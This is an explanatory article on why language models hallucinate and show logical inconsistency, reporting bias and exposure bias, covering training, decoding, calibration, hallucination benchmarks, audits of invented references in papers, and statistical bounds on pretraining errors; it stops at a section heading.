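# Hallucination, logical inconsistency, reporting bias and exposure bias in language models

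## How a language model is trained and how it writes

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained on very large collections of text and then trained further to answer questions. Four defects recur in these models. They state made-up facts (hallucination). They give answers that cannot all be true together (logical inconsistency). They learn a skewed picture of the world because people write about some things more than others (reporting bias). They are trained on correct text but, when writing, have to continue their own text, including any mistakes (exposure bias). For each defect, the practical question is how much of it bigger models and more data remove, how much requires a different kind of data, training or scoring, and how much cannot be removed.

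### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into these tokens. In English, most tokens are roughly words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give D/EEP/SEE/K as the split of DEEPSEEK. The model receives a number for each of those four tokens, not the letters.

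From the text so far, called the context, the network computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

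The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation.

Training adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers, billions of them or more) to make the tokens people wrote more probable. The cross-entropy loss measures the model's error. For each token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For the continuation "all the fish", the textbook's model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then, with "all" added to the context, gives "the" 0.77. If it then gives "fish" 0.50 (an invented figure), the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the three, 0.17. The three losses, in natural logarithms, are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.69, which average 0.59 per token. If the model had given "fish"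 only 0.01, the loss for that token would have been 4.61. Gradient descent calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss on a small batch of text, changes them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch.

This calculation uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. As Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, high probability means that text is typical, not that it is correct, because no term in the objective refers to the world. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss on that page falls when the model makes "Sydney" more probable there.

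The model is trained by teacher forcing, which means it learns to predict each token from the correct preceding text, never from its own output. Suppose the text reads "So long and thanks for the", but the model's top prediction for the last word was "all". The loss is calculated from the probability of 0.33 that the model gave to "the". The model's own prediction is then discarded, and it predicts the next token from the real text, with "the" in place. Teacher forcing is also very efficient, because the whole text exists beforehand and a modern network can process all its positions in parallel.

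### Choosing what to write

A trained model writes one token at a time. The network outputs a probability distribution over the next token, a rule called the decoding method picks one, and the program appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until an end marker is picked. The model's parameters do not change during writing. The decoding method is not part of the network, and the same model can write very differently under different methods.

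Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners do not use it with large models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that it is still widely used, and cite Google's Gemini report. Both are probably right about different tasks, since repeatability helps in a test with one correct answer but mostly does not in a conversation.

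The alternative is to draw the token at random according to its probability, so that "all" comes up 44 percent of the time. Plain random sampling has trouble with the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together add up to something. If the tail holds 2 percent of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about four tokens from it. One common remedy is temperature: divide every score by a number τ before applying softmax. A τ below 1 sharpens the distribution and a τ above 1 flattens it. Jurafsky and Martin give these figures for the toy vocabulary:

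| Next token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which removes the tail of the distribution. The method keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.75, the toy example keeps "all" and "the" (together 0.77), whose probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43. The set is larger where more continuations are plausible, whereas top-k sampling, an older rule, always keeps the same number of tokens, which is too few in some places and too many in others.

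Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each one, and drops all but the few with the highest total probability. Suppose the first token could be A (0.5) or B (0.4), and the best follow-up has probability 0.4 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a total probability of 0.20, while a beam of two also keeps B and finds the text with probability 0.36. In practice the score is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Every added token lowers that sum, which favors short texts, so implementations divide it by a power of the text's length, with an exponent between 0.6 and 1 according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Beam search works well for translation and summarization, where the input largely determines the output.

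Searching for the most probable text works badly for open-ended writing. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 beams produced a sentence that named the same Mexican university over and over. In human text, by contrast, the probabilities the model assigns to tokens jump up and down, because people keep writing somewhat unexpected things. GPT-2 Large has under 800 million parameters, and a current assistant is unlikely to repeat itself so crudely. Still, the experiment shows that the most probable text can differ from the best text.

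### From base model to assistant

The training described so far is pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text even when the user wanted something else. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model was told to translate "The small dog" into French and instead wrote, in English, about the dog crossing the road.

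Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by assembling many thousands of instructions with good responses and training the model to predict the response tokens given the instruction, using the same cross-entropy loss and teacher forcing as before. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model typically writes the responses itself. These responses are scored, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Training on text the model itself generated is called on-policy training.

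The scores come mainly from human preferences and automatic checks. To use human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick. People can prefer a false answer. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public preference dataset, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup includes the claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Automatic checks are used for tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

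A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before giving its answer, usually through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. The steps become part of the context, so later predictions can build on them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, the improvement came from the change in method, and training on more of the same kind of text would have been a less direct way to achieve it.

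The scale of a language model refers to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. A scaling law is an empirical formula relating these quantities to performance, most often to the cross-entropy loss on text that was not used in training. The textbook cites a well-known scaling law, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, in which the best number of parameters and the best number of training tokens each grow as the square root of the available computation. With four times the computation, the best model has twice as many parameters and is trained on twice as much data.

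It is easy to read too much into such a law. It forecasts an average over all tokens, most of them routine, and the average can fall steadily while a particular kind of error hardly moves. The loss also has a floor. In the decomposition that Aboulalaâ sets out, cross-entropy is the sum of two terms,

$$\text{cross-entropy}=H(P)+D(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove, and $D(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution $P_\theta$ lies from the distribution $P$ of the text. Training can shrink only the second term. A model that got it to zero would match human writing perfectly, common errors and habitual omissions included.

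### Calibration

A language model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. The standard illustration is weather forecasting, which Kalai and colleagues take from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecast a 70 percent chance, on about 20 percent of the days for which she forecast 20 percent, and so on. Calibration is a weaker property than knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

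Cross-entropy training pushes a model toward calibration. Suppose that in some context the next word is "rain" 70 percent of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 there. A model that gives it 0.9 has a lower loss when the word is "rain", but a much higher loss when it isn't, so its average is 0.76. A model that gives it 0.5 averages 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and can undo this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that calibration was worse after reinforcement learning.

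### Where the four defects enter

The training objective and the way models are scored both contribute to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A specific date typically follows a question about a birthday, and the training loss adds no penalty if the date is false. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"). A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention.

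A response can be logically inconsistent without getting any outside fact wrong. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a response that solves 2x + 3 = 11 by correctly reaching 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. The training loss is a sum over single tokens, each compared with the training text, and no term measures whether two statements could both be true. Within one response, the model at least has its earlier steps in context, but when a user asks two related questions in separate conversations, it writes the second answer without the first in context.

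The training data contain reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen or are true and how often people mention them. Writers seldom mention that a sheep is white, because readers assume it, but they do mention when one is black. A model that perfectly matched the frequencies in the text would therefore make white sheep seem rarer than they are.

Exposure bias arises because teacher forcing trains a model only on contexts that people wrote, while a model generating text has to continue its own. When Holtzman and colleagues ran a prompt about unicorns with plain random sampling, GPT-2 wrote about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and soon afterwards had them saying "Lunch, marge." They attribute this to the model sampling too many unlikely tokens, which left it with a context from which it could not return to human-like text. It is less clear how much of the problem came from training, because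 nucleus sampling largely avoided the incoherence without any change to the model.

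## What counts as a hallucination, and how it is measured

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as true, but that is false or not supported by the material the model was given. It is intrinsic if it contradicts that material, as when a summary reports five injuries from a factory fire and the source article reports three. If a user supplies no article and asks when the factory opened, and the model makes up a year, the hallucination is extrinsic, and detecting it requires checking an outside source. Some researchers also call a detail extrinsic when the source text doesn't mention it, even if the detail is true.

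A statement is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text, and factual if it agrees with the world. Suppose an article wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A summary that repeats the error is faithful but not factual. Changing it to Canberra would make the summary factual but no longer faithful to the article. Faithfulness is the right standard when a lawyer wants a witness statement summarized, because the lawyer needs the witness's mistakes left in.

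### Lies, reasoning errors and borderline cases

Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. Hallucination doesn't depend on belief or intention, so a made-up birthday counts as one whether or not anything inside the network represents it as made up. A count of wrong answers therefore can't show whether a model is deceiving anyone.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning errors are hallucinations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) treats an output as hallucinated if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its context support it, and excludes faulty reasoning such as 1 + 1 = 3. Kalai and colleagues class a wrong count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt. The narrower definition is more practical because the two kinds of error have different remedies. A model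 that lacks a fact, such as a birthday, should say so, but one that miscounts letters already has the information and should count more carefully.

Common misconceptions are a similar case. If a model says that bats are blind, any test that compares answers with the truth will count an error. One older benchmark, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite such answers. But the model has learned the claim from what many people wrote rather than making it up, and more text of the same kind could make the error more likely. Fan and colleagues therefore treat skewed or outdated training data as a problem separate from hallucination. Their definition is hard to apply directly because people outside the AI companies mostly can't see a model's training data.

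An outdated fact is false today but was true when someone wrote it down. For example, a model that names a former prime minister as the current one is wrong, though adding "as of 2024" might make the statement true. Fiction is easier to classify. An invented court case is a hallucination in a legal brief, but not when a novelist asks for one, because the novelist does not take it as true.

A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries. The correct guess is true, so it isn't a hallucination, but it comes from the same process as the wrong ones, and a grader who sees only the answer will give it full credit. If the user had asked for the birthday stated in a biography that doesn't mention it, even the correct guess would be unfaithful to the biography.

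### How the metric decides the ranking

Many tests sort a model's responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and then combine the counts into a score. The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 45 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 50% | 45% |
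| Wrong ÷ all responses that are not right | 90% | 18% |
| Right minus wrong | 5 | 35 |

A is ahead on accuracy and B is ahead on the other two measures. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points, A scores 50 − 45λ and B scores 45 − 10λ, so B scores higher when λ exceeds 1/7. A is therefore better for a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, while B is better for a nurse looking up a dose, where λ is far above 1/7.

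The share of non-correct responses that are wrong measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, but doesn't account for how often it fails. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones scores 100 percent, although it makes half as many errors as B. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, the best possible score.

### AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use this share as their hallucination rate. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Their benchmark originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer without web search or other tools, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.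 Jackson and colleagues drew on recent sources where they could, and consider it fair if this disadvantages models with older training data.

A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in the four classes, the measures are:

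$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent, respectively.

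Scores have since risen a lot. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out saturated ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score (formerly the index) of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Carbon with 11 percent.

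These figures imply that out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got 68 right and about 22 wrong. Its hallucination rate is roughly 69 percent, the share of wrong answers among the 32 questions it didn't get right. Carbon got about 59 right and only about 5 wrong. The two models differ in much the same way as A and B.

Argon's 4 percent is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. On the rest of those questions, it either abstained or was partially correct. Since its net score is not in the top three, its accuracy must be below 50 percent. If its accuracy were 45 percent, for example, Argon would have given about two wrong answers per 100 questions.

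Two versions of one model can also differ in this way. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the original question set. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. The newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score did not change.

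The question sets differ, so comparisons with 2025 are rough, but the best models can clearly answer many more questions correctly than the best models of a year ago. Their behavior on questions they can't answer correctly has changed less consistently. Fable 5.1 still gives wrong answers about as readily as Grok 4 did, while Carbon and Argon mostly avoid them.

### HalluHard

AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test longer conversations in which models cite their sources. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. After the model answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

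For the first three subjects, the grading system extracts individual claims from the answers, finds the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist, is wrongly identified, or doesn't support the claim. For example, a model cited a real paper on a question set called SimpleQA and wrote that it covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would have missed this error. For programming, the grader flags a whole answer if it contains an invented package, import or function.

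These are the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
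| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped a lot on research and medical questions, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions or Opus 4.5 on coding. On the research questions, search mostly solved bad references. The share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent. Claims that the source did not support remained common even with search, at 29.5 percent of claims for Opus 4.5 and 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2, partly because the models could not open the PDFs they found.

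The average rate also fell as model size increased, from 85.1 percent for GPT-5-nano to 75.9 percent for GPT-5-mini and 71.8 percent for the full GPT-5. This 13-point drop is less than half the drop that search produced for Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5's 60 percent rate includes true claims with the wrong citation, and the questions are deliberately hard, so the rate does not mean that 60 percent of what the model told people was false. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family had a rate of around 1 percent even without browsing. HalluHard scores only the claims a model makes, so it gives no separate credit for abstaining. The grader is a language model, and on a sample of about 120 claims it agreed with human annotators 87.9 percent of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. Both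 models in the table are from 2025, so their rates no longer describe the best systems.

In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented and more likely to make something up when it was real but obscure. They suggest that invented titles are absent from the training data, while obscure ones appear just enough for a model to try guessing.

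### Invented references in published papers

Benchmarks don't measure how many hallucinations end up in real documents, because their questions are not a sample of what people ask and users may catch errors before they do any harm. To find out, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. References suit this kind of audit because a cited paper either exists or doesn't.

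Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1 percent of them. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove news articles and other non-academic sources and to repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a title if Google Scholar listed the paper or if at least three other records cited or mentioned it.

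Some real papers still slip through all these steps, so a missing title doesn't prove fabrication. But references also went unmatched before ChatGPT existed, at a fairly steady rate, and Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as the level of ordinary error. For each month *t* they estimate $\epsilon_t$, the increase since November 2022 in the probability that a reference is unmatched, adjusting for the journals and other venues the references point to. With $R_t$ references in that month, the estimated number of invented ones is

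$$N_t=R_t\cdot\epsilon_t$$

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references. This is a statistical excess, so there is no list of the individual references. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues forecast the September to December portion by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts.

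The estimate is probably low. The audit leaves out the 18.2 percent of references without a title. It accepts titles with small differences in wording, and it accepts a fake title if enough other papers have already copied it. It also misses real titles with invented authors or journals. This could matter because *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in which only 66 were complete fabrications. The audit also doesn't detect real papers cited for claims they don't contain, which is the main problem in HalluHard.

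The main assumption is that ordinary errors stayed at their 2022 level. To check the result, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In all four, the share found to be invented was consistent with the statistical estimate. The evidence linking the problem to AI is indirect but fairly strong. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more missing references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with such signs.

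A separate audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, also found a rapid rise in fabricated references, but in a much smaller share of papers than Zhao and colleagues found. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that this share had risen by at least 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every collection. Part of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have neither, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) explains.

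Zhao and colleagues point out that the numbers kept rising while reasoning models and search tools improved. The models could still have become more accurate, because the number of invented references in print depends on how many authors use a model, how many references they take from it and how many they check, as well as how often it invents one. If twice as many authors use a model that fabricates a third less often, the total still rises. The audit does not record which model, if any, produced each reference, and its observations stop in August 2025. Earlier experiments that asked models directly for references found fabrication rates from 19.9 to 91.4 percent, depending on the model and the date. Only repeating such tests on newer models can show whether they fabricate less often.

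## The statistical argument that pretraining produces false statements

A base model trained on text full of mistakes will repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model makes false statements even if its training text contains none. They compare writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors, and prove that a model that does badly at the easier task must also make errors when it writes.

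The proof needs a premise about how closely the model fits its training text, because a model that fits badly can avoid false statements entirely. One example is a model that replies "I don't know" to everything, which gives almost no probability to what people actually write. Another is a model that only recites passages from its error-free training text, which gives no probability to any new sentence. Kalai and colleagues measure fit with a form of calibration.

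### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible responses into valid ones and errors. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error, and an abstention counts as valid. In their Is-It-Valid problem, a program must classify one response at a time as valid or an error. Half of the responses are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random, so a program that guesses will be wrong half the time.

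Any language model can classify responses as valid or invalid without further training. A response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27 percent. A model that has memorized Einstein's birthday gives the right date a probability near 1 and every other date a probability near 0, so this rule classifies all 365 dates correctly.

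Theorem 1 relates the two tasks:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{\max_c|\mathcal V_c|}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|}-\delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model's response is an error, for prompts that come up as often as they do in the training text.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the threshold rule gets wrong.
- $|\mathcal V_c|$ and $|\mathcal E_c|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses to a prompt $c$. For birthdays the fraction is 2/364, because the right date and an abstention are both valid.
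- $\delta$ is the miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own responses that lie above the threshold and the share of the training text's responses that do.

The threshold rule can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof handles them separately. The first is accepting an error. If a prompt has $K$ possible errors, each makes up $1/(2K)$ of the test items for that prompt, but the rule accepts an error only if the model writes it with probability above $1/K$. The model therefore writes each accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

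The rule may also reject a valid response. Suppose 30 percent of the responses in the training text lie below the threshold. These are all valid and make up 15 percent of the test items, and the rule gets every one of them wrong. A calibrated model also writes below-threshold responses 30 percent of the time. Very little of that 30 percent is valid, because only a few of the possible responses are valid and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest are errors, so nearly 30 percent of the model's responses are below-threshold errors, about twice the 15 percent of test items that the rule wrongly rejects.

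The bound can be almost exact. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and ignore abstention. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the rule rejects all 365 dates, including the right one. It misclassifies every valid item but none of the errors, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. The miscalibration is zero because everything lies below the threshold both in the model and in the text. Theorem 1 then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

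### Why pretraining keeps the miscalibration small

The bound has force only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training makes it small. Suppose 70 percent of the training text's responses lie above the threshold, but the model puts only 60 percent of its probability there, so δ is 0.10. Multiply the probability of each of those responses by about 1.56 and rescale everything to sum to 1. Their share rises to 70 percent, and the average loss per response falls by about 0.02. In general, if $s$ is the multiplier and $\mathcal L$ the loss,

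$$\delta=\left|\frac{d\mathcal L}{ds}\right|_{s=1}$$

So whenever δ isn't zero, a small change of this kind lowers the loss, and gradient descent favors such changes. This is a reason to expect a small δ, not a proof that any actual model has one, because it assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum.

OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 fit the argument, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, which optimizes something other than cross-entropy. But the plots don't measure δ. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates. Calibration over single tokens isn't equivalent either, since a trigram model, which predicts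 each word from the two before it, is naturally calibrated at that level and still writes mostly gibberish.

The premise is modest in that it concerns a single threshold, while the usual measures of calibration cover the whole range of probabilities. Anyone with access to the training text and the model's probabilities could estimate δ by comparing the shares of training and generated responses that lie above the threshold.

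### Facts without a pattern

Theorem 1 leaves open when the Is-It-Valid problem is hard. The clearest case is what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, whose answers are random and independent of one another. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. Kalai and Vempala, who proved an earlier version of the result without prompts or abstentions, use the example of a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. In contrast, a model can learn the rule behind the inequality 572 < 120523. Even lunches become partly predictable if many people eat the same thing every day, and a model may then hallucinate less about them.

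A model can't learn a date from training text that doesn't contain it. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often such missing facts come up, using the training data alone. For example, a tiny training set might have ten examples that state someone's birthday: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two people with obituaries in a local paper. If one example is removed at random, there is a two in ten chance that the other nine don't mention the person it was about, because only the two people with obituaries appear just once. The method therefore estimates that about 20 percent of the birthdays in further text of this kind will be new to the model. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

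The singleton rate is the quantity used in the estimate, the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once:

$$\text{sr}=\frac{|\mathcal S|}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathcal S$ is the set of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer other than an abstention. In the example, two of the four people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20 percent because it is a share of the examples. The singletons only indicate how many facts the model has not seen at all. The errors in the theorem are not errors about the singletons themselves, since a model can memorize a date that it has seen once.

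Since the missing birthdays are independent of everything in the training text, one can imagine nature choosing them after training is over. The threshold rule then has no information about them and is wrong half the time on average. Doubling this, as in Theorem 1, gives back the full missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate. Theorem 2 states the result. With a probability of at least 99 percent over the random facts and training examples, any learning algorithm produces a model with

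$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{E}-u(N),\qquad u(N)=\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $E$ is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays, and $u(N)$ covers sampling error. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and no miscalibration, the bound is therefore 20 percent minus about 0.5 percentage points and minus a sampling term that depends on the amount of data. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate stays below an upper limit, again with 99 percent probability:

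| Training examples | Sampling term | Lower bound for any model with δ = 0 | Upper limit for the calibrated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bound rises down the table because the estimate gets more precise, not because models get worse with more data. With 100,000 examples the sampling term is larger than the singleton rate, so the bound is negative and useless.

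The calibrated method memorizes every date in the training text. For people whose dates aren't there, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks a date at random. A small change, abstaining whenever the person is new, would remove all its errors. That model would have a δ of about 0.20, because a date follows in about 20 percent of the cases where it gives all its probability to abstaining. Its cross-entropy loss would be enormous. An obituary states the date of birth and doesn't say that the writer doesn't know it, so pretraining trains a model to produce a date in an obituary even when the person is new.

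The theory assumes that each fact has one correct answer and one way of writing it, that the training text has no errors, and that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these idealized conditions fail, but for the last condition this depends on the users. Users who ask mostly about famous people will run into fewer missing facts than they would if their questions matched the training text, and users who ask mostly about their neighbors will run into more.

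### What more data changes

Theorem 2 holds for any learning algorithm, so it applies to models of any size. A larger model can memorize more of the dates in its training text, but it can't memorize dates that the text doesn't contain.

More training data can lower the singleton rate because some facts that had appeared only once appear again, but new text also adds facts that appear only once. If the set of facts is fixed, the first effect eventually outweighs the second. For example, if the text mentions 1,000 people equally often, the expected singleton rate is about 37 percent after 1,000 examples and less than 1 percent after 5,000.

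Much real text is open-ended, because people keep writing new obituaries and meeting minutes. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and a long tail of others is rare, a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once, however large the data set. The singleton rate can still fall as the data grows, because it is a share of the examples and not of the distinct items. Suppose the number of distinct facts grows with the square root of the number of examples, and half of the facts always appear once. More data of the same kind then reduces the problem, but cutting the singleton rate to a tenth takes 100 times as much data, which contains 10 times as many singletons.

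The argument doesn't apply to facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala's example is the title of a scientific paper. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes, so few titles should be missing from the training text, apart from those of very recent papers. Models still invent references, as the audits of published papers confirmed, so missing facts can't be the main explanation. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store everything in its training text. It may also fail to retrieve a fact that it has stored. Either way, looking titles up in a database while writing should help, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

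### Errors that a better model removes

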